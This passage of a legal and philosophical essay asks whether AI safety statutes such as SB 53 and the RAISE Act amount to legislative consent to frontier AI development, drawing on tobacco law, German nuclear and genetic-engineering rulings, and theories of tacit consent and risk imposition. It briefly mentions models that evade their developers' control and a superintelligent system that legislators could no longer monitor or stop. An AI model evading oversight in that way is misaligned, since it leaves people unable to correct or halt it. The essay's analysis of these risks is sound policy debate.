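R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies challenged the Act in a Kentucky federal court as a violation of free speech. The trial judge struck down the ban on claiming that regulation makes a product safer. The Sixth Circuit reversed the judge on that point in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery, Inc. v. U.S.* (2012).

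Section 331(tt) was difficult for the government to defend because it covers "any express or implied statement" directed to consumers through the media, without specifying the speakers. Read literally, it might have barred a doctor from saying on television that FDA rules had made cigarettes less harmful. The appeals court held that it applies only to commercial speech, which the government may restrict if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The provision met that test by preventing tobacco companies from confusing consumers about the FDA's role.

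The judges struck down the Act's ban on colour and images in most tobacco advertising and its ban on free gifts with a purchase. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012), the Supreme Court declined in April 2013 to hear the case. A rule like the one the judges upheld would have a fair chance of surviving if applied to AI companies, though they upheld it for an industry with a long history of misleading its customers about health.

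### Do frontier AI laws have such a clause?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to have one. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a false claim that California had found a model safe. It would not stop a company from truthfully advertising that it complies with SB 53. The law's savings clause preserves other legal duties but contains no disclaimer of approval. The omission matters more in New York, where a large developer will soon be able to describe itself as registered with the Department of Financial Services. Many customers would take that to mean someone had checked its models.

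The EU AI Act comes closer. Recital 63 says that classifying an AI system as high-risk doesn't mean its use is lawful under other laws, and recital 137 makes a similar point about the Act's transparency duties. But these are only recitals, and they concern AI systems. The Act has no counterpart for general-purpose models.

An older American law would be a better model than the tobacco rule. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register its shares and disclose its finances before it sells them to the public. Section 23 states that registration does not mean the government has approved the shares or judged their merits, and makes it unlawful to tell a buyer otherwise. Section 23 thus addresses both courts and sellers, whereas section 331(tt) only restricts what consumers may be told. A frontier AI law could likewise state that nothing in the law, and no filing under it, is a finding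 that frontier development should proceed.

Such a clause would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. New Jersey's legislature denied in 2014 that it was authorizing sports betting, but the courts looked instead at what its law did. Congress wrote a neutral clause in 1997, but five justices still found an answer in other statutes. A disclaimer controls only the law that contains it, and a later legislature can forget to repeat it.

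### Where the comparison is weak

The tobacco ruling held only that one federal agency lacked the power to regulate cigarettes. It didn't give cigarette makers the kind of protection from lawsuits that California's safe harbor rule provides, and the Court had already held in 1992 that federal labelling law still allowed smokers to bring some kinds of lawsuit. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion. If Congress had permitted cigarettes, that permission mainly protected their makers from federal agencies.

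Cigarettes also had an enormous market before Congress required the first warning. About four in ten American adults smoked in 1965. The year before, a cabinet secretary had warned Congress that putting cigarettes under the FDA's statute might outlaw them, which he thought the public would not accept after Prohibition. Congress also knew about the deaths it was tolerating, because the Surgeon General had just described them. Legislators voting on frontier AI face a catastrophe that may never happen and whose probability experts dispute, so their votes are weaker evidence that they accepted the risk.

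The products also differ. A cigarette sold in 2000 was much the same as one sold in 1965, so a premise that cigarettes would stay on sale covered both. Frontier developers intend each model to be more capable than the last. A judge could reasonably find that a legislature regulating the models of 2025 assumed companies would go on selling them. Finding that the legislature had also agreed to whatever those companies build next would require a much bolder inference.

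## Nuclear power and genetic engineering in Germany: when courts asked for a decision by parliament

In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a 1959 statute on nuclear power covered a type of reactor that was still experimental. The statute openly promoted nuclear energy, so the court had firmer grounds for finding that the legislature had decided to allow it than the American justices had with cigarettes. The court also held that only the legislature could make that decision. In 1989 a court in Kassel went further and stopped the construction of an insulin plant because parliament had not yet decided whether to allow genetic engineering.

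### The essential-decisions doctrine

Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, officials need statutory authority to significantly restrict a citizen's freedom. During the 1970s the Constitutional Court extended this principle, requiring the legislature to make the essential decisions itself in areas that matter greatly for basic rights, rather than leave them to ministers. In December 1977, for example, the court held that legislatures, not education ministries, had to decide whether schools should teach sex education.

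Judges decide whether a matter needs a statute by looking at the subject and at how heavily the rules would affect basic rights. They also check that the statute itself settles the main standards. A law that only directed a ministry to regulate reactors as it saw fit would fail, because the ministry would make the essential decisions.

The doctrine doesn't reserve every important decision for parliament. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Bundesverfassungsgericht (Federal Constitutional Court) rejected the idea that parliament has a monopoly on such decisions just because only its members are directly elected. The chancellor and the president have their own powers under the Basic Law, and the court regarded their authority as democratic too.

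### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, officials granted the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder turns uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued and lost in the local administrative court.

The appeals court for North Rhine-Westphalia took his worries more seriously. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act forbade anyone to build or run a reactor without a licence, but the appeals judges thought parliament had never properly decided about breeder reactors, whose plutonium might endanger safety and civil liberties. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they considered the section unconstitutional to the extent that it let officials license breeders. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court,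 where the federal government replied that the appeals judges had applied the essential-decisions doctrine too broadly.

On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed with the appeals court that the choice for or against civil nuclear power was an essential decision, which only the legislature could make, because it affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. But the legislature had already made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, and the judges held that it "includes fast breeder reactors".

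That was generous to parliament, because the Act dated from 1959 and the German breeder project began in Karlsruhe only in 1960, according to Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. But the Act's wording did cover breeders, since section 7 applied to installations for producing or splitting nuclear fuel and a breeder does both. The judges also held that parliament didn't have to explicitly accept the risks of breeders. It was enough that it had chosen to promote nuclear energy and "bears the political responsibility for the consequences".

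Parliament had not yet examined breeder technology or its possible consequences, such as nuclear waste. The court found this acceptable because Kalkar was only a prototype. Building it would help parliament prepare a decision about breeders on an industrial scale, which the judges did not expect before the 1990s. This argument has a weakness, because a country that has spent billions on a prototype is no longer choosing freely. It would also be hard to apply to frontier AI models, which companies usually sell without waiting for a legislature to study them.

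The court added that if unforeseen developments cast doubt on the legislature's original decision, the constitution may oblige it to reconsider. This condition would apply to any older statute on a fast-moving technology. The judges left it mainly to politicians to decide when a review was due, because they saw no legal standard for predicting whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful. A reluctant parliament could therefore delay the review for a long time.

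### Risks that everyone has to bear

Section 7 allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The appeals court had wanted more concrete criteria, but the Constitutional Court preferred the open wording because it required officials to raise their demands as knowledge improved, whereas a fixed limit might soon be out of date. The Constitutional Court also read the Act as requiring a lower probability of an accident the more serious the harm would be.

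Some risk would still remain, and the court accepted that officials could license a reactor without being certain that it would never cause damage. It explained in a headnote that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any state approval of technology. It held that uncertainties beyond the limits of practical reason are unavoidable, and that all citizens must bear them as a burden of living in society. The farmer could fairly have objected that he bore more of this burden than someone in Munich did.

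Parliament had authorized the technology, but officials still had to approve each plant and could refuse. Four months after the ruling, the agenda in the Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) included an opposition motion on the Kalkar prototype and a government-party motion to set up an inquiry commission. The builders finished the reactor in 1985. By then, as Marth recounts, the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The state withheld the final licence, and the federal government gave up the project in 1991.

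A legislature that authorizes an industry can later reverse its decision, though it may have to pay compensation. The German parliament did so with nuclear power. A 2002 statute set out to end its use, and a 2010 amendment extended the plants' lives. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, parliament cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Pressemeldung BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* recounts. The court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) largely upheld the 2011 law but required compensation for some investments that companies had made in reliance on the extension.

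### The insulin plant at Frankfurt

Genetic engineering had no statute like the Atomic Energy Act. The government issued safety guidelines in 1978, but they bound only publicly funded research, and industry followed them voluntarily. Officials drafted statutes in 1978 and 1979, but the government dropped the idea in 1981. From 1988 a production plant needed a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act, the general law on industrial pollution.

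The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically altered bacteria. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reported that environmental groups had delayed the $40 million project and that Hoechst's chairman called one setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous". In a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, the Greens complained that licensing offices lacked expertise and had relied on a commission of specialists whose legal powers nobody had defined. They cited Hoechst's plant as the clearest example.

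Neighbours challenged Hoechst's permits, and on 6 November 1989 the Hesse Administrative Court of Appeal in Kassel ruled for them in urgent proceedings. Hoechst had to stop construction immediately, the Los Angeles Times reported in *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The court held that nobody could build or run a genetic engineering plant until a statute expressly allowed the use of the technology, and that no existing law, including the pollution law, was enough.

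Hoechst had permits from an office that could have refused them. The Kassel judges found the permits insufficient because the officials had applied a general pollution law, and parliament had not considered genetic engineering when it passed that law. On this view, a licence for a particular plant can't replace a decision by parliament about the technology.

### Protection before liberty

The judges based their ruling on the state's duty to protect life and health. Basic rights mainly restrain the state, but German courts also read some of them as requiring the state to protect people from one another. Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues (1993), in *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, a report for the German parliament, explain that the Kassel court strongly favored this duty over liberty, putting protection against hazards ahead of Hoechst's freedom to do research and carry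 on its business.

Many German jurists objected to the Kassel ruling. Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher, whom Gloede and colleagues quote, argued that the court had reversed the constitution's presumption of liberty, under which the state must justify a ban and citizens need not justify using a basic right. The judges required a statute before Hoechst could start, whereas the government would ordinarily have needed one to stop it.

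*Kalkar* only partly supported them. The Constitutional Court was reviewing an existing statute, so it didn't have to decide whether people could build reactors if parliament had not legislated. The essential-decisions doctrine requires parliament to decide, but it doesn't by itself settle what is allowed until parliament does so.

A defender of the Kassel ruling could answer that a permit is an act of the state. By granting one, officials expose the neighbours to a danger, and they should need parliament's authority to do that. A critic would reply that the permit requirement restricted a freedom Hoechst already had, so if the law behind the requirement was inadequate, Hoechst should be free to proceed without a permit. That is logically consistent, but it would leave the neighbours worse off, because a gap in the safety law would remove the need for any official approval.

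The duty to protect life also counted in Hoechst's favour to some extent. Diabetics need insulin, and the American company Eli Lilly had sold insulin made with altered bacteria since 1982. Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher proposed weighing the operator's rights against those of the people affected, which would allow an insulin plant, for example, to be treated differently from work on a dangerous virus.

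Gerd Winter, a law professor in Bremen, and his colleagues valued the ruling because it was radical. In their view, the judges had shown that society no longer accepts technical progress automatically, and that only a joint decision can permit it. Gloede and colleagues say the court raised the right question, but suspect it paid too little attention to how risks differ between technologies. They report that later courts and most legal writers did not follow its strict answer.

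### The Act of 1990

The ruling bound only the parties to the case, and the federal government thought existing law was sufficient, but the ruling alarmed companies and laboratories across the country. Gabriele Wurzel and Ernst Merz, a state official and a judge who wrote about the new law in a collection by Müller-Neumann, Langenbucher and colleagues (1991), recall fears that it would in practice halt all genetic engineering in research and industry. The Bundestag, the elected house of parliament, passed the Genetic Engineering Act on 29 March 1990, less than five months after the ruling, and the act took effect on 1 July.

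The Act sorts work in laboratories and factories into four safety levels, from no expected risk to high risk. The duties depend on the level and on whether the purpose is research or commerce:

| | Level 1 | Levels 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial plant | Licence | Licence |
| New research laboratory | Registration three months ahead | Licence |
| Further commercial work at the same or a lower level | Registration two months ahead | Licence |
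| Further research at the same or a lower level | Records only | Registration two months ahead |

Officials may license a plant only if the operator has taken the precautions that science and technology require and no harm to people or the environment is expected. An applicant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the licence. Officials therefore judge whether the plant is safe. They do not ask whether Germany needs more insulin or whether genetic engineering is a good thing, because Parliament has already settled that.

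Releasing altered organisms into the environment was more controversial, because scientists had little experience of how the organisms would behave. An applicant needed the consent of the Federal Health Office and had to show that any expected harm was acceptable in relation to the purpose of the release, so here officials did have to weigh benefits against dangers.

Operators also had to pay up to 160 million Deutschmarks for damage caused by genetic modification, even if they were not at fault. The government's draft had set no limit, and the opposition voted against adding one. Victims who could prove fault could still sue for more under the general law. These rules protected victims better than proposals to shield certified AI developers from lawsuits would, but the cap also made it easier for operators to buy insurance and stay in business.

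### Two purposes in one clause

Section 1 of the Act says its purposes are to protect people, animals, plants and the environment from the hazards of genetic engineering, and to create a legal framework for researching, developing, using and promoting it. No frontier AI law in Europe or America permits development as plainly. Together with the licensing rules, the clause amounts to strong permission, subject to conditions.

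Environmental groups wanted the second purpose removed. They pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act was the only other German law on environmental or technical safety with such a purpose, and that nobody had thought of using traffic law to promote the car industry. Opposition members feared that the clause would weaken the protection. Lukes, a law professor, told parliament that it would have little practical force, and Gloede and colleagues found that he was right. Lawyers agreed that protection came first, and nobody could use the clause to claim a subsidy.

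Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher still thought the clause useful, because it showed that parliament approved of the technology. They also thought it might restrain officials who applied the licensing rules too strictly or politicians who wanted to abandon genetic engineering. Winter and his colleagues considered it superfluous, because it required neither officials nor operators to do anything. The clause still matters for the question of authorization, however, because it shows whether parliament decided that genetic engineering should go ahead.

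Parliament later stated the permission more fully. One purpose of the 2007 version of the *Gentechnikgesetz* is to ensure that producers can use conventional methods, organic methods or genetic engineering to make food and other products, and can sell them.

### Deliberation under pressure

Parliament wanted to remove an obstacle. Gloede and colleagues write that such a long and disputed law has seldom passed so quickly. They attribute this to a wish to secure research, keep industry in Germany competitive and respond to the Kassel ruling. The government had already decided in favour of the technology before the vote. In a reply to the Greens dated early March, it called genetic engineering an important key technology and welcomed its growing use in industry (Bundesregierung, *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch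 hergestellter Produkte*, 1990). Companies and scientists had first opposed a statute but came to support one, partly because the courts and licensing offices were causing them trouble.

The speed made proper scrutiny difficult. When the draft reached the Bundesrat, the house that represents the states, its committees proposed 253 amendments on 349 pages, a record in its forty-year history. The Bundesrat gave up on discussing them one by one and agreed on a few general points instead. This happened in September 1989, before the Kassel ruling, so the ruling can't have caused all of the haste.

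But parliament had been studying the subject for years. An inquiry commission that worked from 1984 to 1987 made almost 200 recommendations, including binding safety rules for laboratories and factories. A committee held three days of public hearings on the draft in January 1990. The European Community was also about to adopt two directives on the technology, so Germany would soon have needed new rules anyway.

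Members also had an alternative to the Act, because the Greens moved a five-year moratorium on all genetic engineering, in research as well as industry. It would have closed laboratories and plants that were already running. The majority rejected it on 29 March and passed the Act by roll call with the governing coalition's votes. Neither the European Parliament nor the legislatures of California and New York voted on a proposal to halt frontier training.

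The Kassel ruling also gave German members reason to think that courts might stop more plants if parliament passed nothing, whereas frontier development would have continued in California if SB 53 had failed. A vote for the German Act was therefore much closer than a vote for SB 53 to a vote to let the technology continue. Members could remove the obstacle only by deciding the question that the judges had put to them, and they did decide it, though many did so quickly and along party lines.

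The quarrel continued after the decision. Industry soon complained that the Act had brought neither the legal certainty nor the public acceptance industry had hoped for.

### A rule that few courts apply

Genetic engineering in the United States developed without such a decision. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, issued safety guidelines in 1976, but they were binding only on projects the agency ran or funded. No court told private companies to wait for Congress to approve the technology.

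American law also reserves some large questions for the legislature, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA*, but that rule limits agencies that want to regulate. Both the American rule and the Kassel ruling leave the choice to elected legislators. Until they decide, however, the American rule holds back the agency and lets the company carry on, while the Kassel ruling required the company to hold back.

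German courts have mostly returned to the presumption of liberty as well. Suppose a resident of Frankfurt asked a court to stop a company from training a frontier model nearby, on the ground that no statute expressly allows it. She could cite the Kassel ruling, but she would have to persuade the judges to revive a rule that their colleagues abandoned. She would do better to argue that the state had failed in its duty to protect her, but even if she won, the judges would normally let parliament choose the remedy.

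A legislature can also impose the rule on itself. The Atomic Energy Act did this for nuclear power by prohibiting unlicensed reactors, so the judges in *Kalkar* could cite a decision by parliament. When California passed SB 53, no court or earlier statute had required the legislature's permission for frontier AI development.

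## Whether regulating an activity amounts to consenting to it

The judges in Kassel wanted a statute before anyone used genetic engineering. Critics of frontier AI more often ask for consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a South African column, asks when the rest of the world consented to AI and calls for a referendum. Abiri ends his essay on Anthropic's constitution by complaining, "The rest of us were not consulted."

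A defender of the frontier AI laws could answer that the people's representatives knew the risk and consented to development when they chose to impose duties rather than a ban. They can also reverse that decision at any time, so the public has not permanently given anything up. People often consent without saying so, and perhaps legislatures do too.

### Silence at a board meeting

The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, worked out when silence counts as consent. To consent, in his sense, is to give someone else a right to act where normally only you may act, and to take on a duty not to interfere. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions:

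1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have terrible consequences for the person.

The fourth condition fails if board members can object only by doing a perfect back handspring. The fifth fails if the chairman is also the local magistrate and imprisons anyone who objects.

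California's legislators met the last two conditions when they voted on SB 53. Any member could have introduced a bill to ban frontier training, at the risk of angering donors and being told that companies would move to Texas. Simmons doesn't think being nervous about the chairman excuses a board member's silence, and the same applies to legislators.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Members knew that frontier models might be dangerous, but they were voting on what developers should disclose. Nobody asked them whether they objected to frontier development, and there was no deadline for objecting. The legislature could ban frontier training next year or in ten years, so its failure to do so by September 2025 is little evidence of consent. Consent can be revocable, as a patient's consent to treatment is, but it has to be given at a particular time. Germany's parliament had such an occasion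 in 1990, when it voted down a moratorium on genetic engineering. California's legislature came closest in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

Michael Davis's *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (2017), a reply to Simmons, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone actually consented, which evidence can rebut. This version suits legislatures better because it doesn't require a chairman to ask the question. One could presume that lawmakers who regulate an activity accept it, then look for signs that they didn't. In California, the vetoed ban and the savings clause are such signs. The presumption is harder to rebut in New York, where the legislature repealed a ban and told large developers to register and pay their share of an office's costs.

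### Whether the public consented

Simmons asked what could oblige a citizen to obey a government. John Locke had claimed that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its highways, tacitly consents to its rule. Simmons objects that people do these things in every country, so on Locke's view every government would be legitimate. The claim that regulation is consent has the same flaw. Legislatures regulate almost everything, including things they detest, so the fact that they regulate an activity doesn't show whether they accept it or merely put up with it.

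Individuals also have few ways of objecting to frontier AI. Those who can cancel a subscription and vote have some, so *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) overstates the problem when it says that people who live inside the companies' AI ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". But cancelling a subscription doesn't remove the risk, because a person who has never used a chatbot could still die of a pathogen that a model helped someone design.

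Most ordinary laws would fail a test that required every citizen's consent. A driver who opposed the speed limit must still obey it, because a majority adopted it by a fair procedure. Defenders of frontier AI laws would therefore do better to drop the word "consent" and say that the majority decided. They would then have to identify the vote in which the majority decided that frontier development should go ahead, and the existing statutes make that difficult.

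Asking the public how an AI model should behave doesn't show whether they consent to its being built. According to Abiri, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans in 2023 to contribute principles for a model's constitution. Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens that would select three constitutions. An AI company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Neither scheme lets participants answer that nobody should build the model.

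LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress require the executive branch to get affirmative congressional approval before using AI in certain high-risk government settings. This would leave less to inference, because congressional silence would count as refusal. The proposal concerns the government's own use of AI, and none of the frontier statutes applies a similar rule to private developers.

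### Whether anyone needs permission to build things

A believer in free enterprise could reject the question, arguing that people in a free society don't need the legislature's approval to write a novel or open a software company. On this view, the lack of authorization is no defect in frontier AI. Some people who want to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models make a related argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports their view that regulating uses would protect innovation by leaving developers free to experiment without burdensome licensing.

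This argument is right about most software, but it is weaker for an activity that endangers people who have no part in it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless something overrides it. The right can't be absolute, because anyone could then veto a neighbour's car or coal stove, which would lead to what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

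Hansson looks for the exception by testing one rule after another. If a risk were acceptable whenever the total benefits exceeded it, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the good of the rest of the country. If people could impose only risks that benefit the person exposed, traffic would stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. Considering the whole system helps, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to drive. But even a system that benefits everyone may leave one class of workers with nearly all the danger and hardly any of the gain. He concludes that others may expose a person to risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

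Frontier AI could conceivably pass this test. A global catastrophe would kill a farmer in Malawi as well as a shareholder in California, but the farmer might also get better medicine and a cheap tutor for her children. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who wants superintelligence prohibited for now, predicts that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to share the benefits, so something other than these laws would have to make the distribution fair.

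John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong someone even if it never harms her. He compares it to a hidden trap, which takes away her option of stepping there safely even if she never goes near it. In a review for the law journal Jotwell, Kenneth Simons doubts that lost options explain the wrong. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge in a patient that could kill her at any time, whatever she does. She has good reason to object, but the sponge makes none of her choices riskier than the others. An AI catastrophe would resemble the sponge more than the trap, since nobody could avoid it by choosing differently.

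Oberdiek's test for permissible risks withstands this criticism. He asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the activity, given how it might benefit or harm them. A person whose life is put at risk for a slightly better search engine could probably reject such a principle.

### Every industry imposes some risk

The believer in free enterprise can reply that this argument would also count against activities we already accept. Power stations pollute and lorries kill pedestrians, yet no parliament voted on whether lorries should exist. Oberdiek answers that even the Amish, who reject modern transport, benefit from a general freedom to impose risks of a similar size. His reviewer worries that this answer reintroduces adding up benefits across people, which Oberdiek criticizes elsewhere.

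*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two other ways to protect people from risk without prohibiting ordinary activities. A risk might violate someone's rights only above a certain threshold, or people might be allowed to impose risks as long as they compensate those whose rights they infringe.

A risk threshold would permit lorries, but perhaps not frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%. Even a 1% chance, spread over ten years, would give everyone alive about a one in a thousand chance of dying from AI each year, roughly eight times an American's risk of dying on the road. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would conclude that the threshold permits frontier AI, and nobody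 has a reliable way to measure the risk. Compensation wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Hansson gives another reason to treat such a risk differently. A society that makes thousands of decisions about road safety can expect good and bad luck to even out, so it makes sense to minimize the average number of deaths. Good luck elsewhere could not offset a nuclear war, and the same is true of losing control of a superintelligent system.

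Hansson requires a fair system and Oberdiek requires a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Neither philosopher says that a legislature must vote first, and either condition might be met without a statute. The case for a public decision needs a further premise: somebody has to judge whether the risk is fair, and it shouldn't be the companies that profit from it. Defenders of free enterprise may accept that premise and still prefer courts, which can judge after an injury whether a company took unreasonable risks. But this works only if the courts still function after the harm and the company can pay for it.

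### What a vote in 2025 could cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply above a minimum level of computing power, with no maximum, so their wording covers a superintelligent model as easily as the models sold in 2025. In *Kalkar*, the German judges let a 1959 statute cover a later type of reactor, though they warned that parliament might have to reconsider. Consent is harder to extend to new cases than a statute's wording. Simmons points out that consent must be intentional, even if it can be insincere. A patient who signs a form that says only "surgery", expecting an operation on her appendix, hasn't agreed to lose a kidney.

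A legislature can foresee something and prepare for it without agreeing to it, as a city does with fires when it buys fire engines. Legislators had some idea of what AI companies might develop, since SB 53 mentions models that evade their developers' control, and several companies had said publicly that they wanted to build superintelligence.

Frazier criticizes officials who legislate for AI "as if it were a static technology". He wants them to target outcomes rather than features of today's models, such as parameter count. A law that forbade certain outcomes would apply to later models without amendment and would restrain developers more than a reporting duty does. But it would still leave open whether anyone should build a superintelligence that met its requirements.

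Self-improving AI raises a further problem for the consent argument, which relies on the legislature's power to change its mind. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) discusses a proposal to give a superintelligent system a role in government. Rost writes that legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. That control might fail with an AI system that understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. A legislature that merely lets a company build such a system has delegated no power to it, but still relies on being able to stop the development later.

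The legislature might also be too slow. Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality* that scholars of new technology speak of a "pacing problem" because technology often changes faster than the law. If AI systems began to build their own successors, much could change in a year between legislative sessions. The promise that lawmakers can always reverse themselves is therefore fairly convincing for the models of 2025, but much less so for the systems that worry people most.

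### People who had no vote

California's legislators answer to Californians, but a catastrophe caused by a model trained there could kill people in Kenya. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the principle, found in several democratic theories, that people should have input into public decisions that affect them. Its examples are loans, university admissions and political content, but the same principle would call for worldwide input on a worldwide risk. Rost cites researchers who argue that developing superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity is an impermissible imposition.

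If consent means everyone must agree, one person could block a project, which leads to the stalemates Hansson describes. Governments also routinely expose foreigners to danger without first giving them a vote, for example by burning coal and keeping nuclear weapons.

The precedents are not very reassuring, however, since many people think that low-lying islands have a fair complaint about coal. Simmons's discussion of majority rule also suggests why a vote in Sacramento counts for less outside California. In the traditional theory, people first agree unanimously to form a political society, and only then does the majority's choice of government bind those who voted against it. A dissenting Californian belongs to the society that voted, but a Kenyan does not, however large the majority in Sacramento.

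There may also be things a legislature can't agree to on anyone's behalf. Simmons (1998) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Consent* that most legal systems won't enforce a person's agreement to be enslaved or killed. Accepting some chance of death is different. People do it whenever they take a job on a fishing boat, but they do it for themselves and usually for pay.

A treaty could bring in other governments, though many are not democratic. A worldwide prohibition on superintelligence raises the same difficulty, because it would also bind people who never voted for it, some of whom may have diseases that a more capable system could help to cure. Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose and doesn't obviously entitle them to a new cure, so it favours the prohibition. Someone who only counts lives saved and lost would not accept this distinction between imposing a risk and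 preventing a cure.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". This would reverse the default rule for the most capable systems. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By Rost's count, more than 133,000 people had signed by spring 2026, and Britain's House of Lords had debated a moratorium.

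The second condition requires public approval as well as safety, so even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted one. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre saying that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Aguirre says the institute did ask, but it did so with an opinion poll of Americans. The Statement doesn't specify whether strong buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, or who would decide whether the public had given it.

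Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collects the objections and replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, who proposed the scheme of certificates and immunity for AI developers, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a prohibition would fail without worldwide coordination, and that a body powerful enough to enforce one might be worse than the danger. He also didn't see how research could continue under a rule that forbids a technology until someone has proved it safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, treated the Statement as a call to stop AI altogether.

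The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a shared aim before they agree on a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. That is fair, because a factory inspector can see a child at a loom much more easily than anyone can tell whether a training run will produce a superintelligence.

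*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes up Ball's challenge by setting out a treaty in detail. It concedes that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the United States' lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though it considers the present course more dangerous in that last respect. Ball could say that this confirms his fears, but the signatories could reply that he must compare those dangers with the dangers of building superintelligence as soon as possible. Mowshowitz complains that Ball offers no third option.

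A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Probably none had before people started using it. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the Statement only asks for adequate safety measures for something that its own developers think could cause human extinction. It doesn't cover technology in general, or even ordinary AI. A weaker condition than strong public buy-in also has some precedent. Germany's parliament voted on nuclear power and genetic engineering, and both went ahead while much of the public was still arguing about them.

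Some people in the industry have evidently thought that the public could refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled colleagues saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it.

### Should people who want a halt support disclosure laws?

People who want to stop frontier development may wonder whether to support a disclosure law if it can look like consent. Animal advocates have argued about a similar choice for decades. In 2012 the law professor Gary Francione debated Bruce Friedrich of Farm Sanctuary, an animal charity. Both wanted people to stop eating animals, but they disagreed about whether campaigns for larger cages help.

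Francione thinks such reforms entrench the use of animals. In *The Abolitionist Approach and Farm Sanctuary Discuss “Happy Meat”* (Francione and Friedrich 2012), he says that welfare standards make the public feel better about eating meat, especially when charities praise the companies that adopt them. Many reforms also save the industry money. He cites an estimate that a large poultry plant could earn an extra $1.87 million a year by killing birds with gas. In a law review article, he argues that as long as animals are property, a law regulating their use forbids only cruelty that the use doesn't require.

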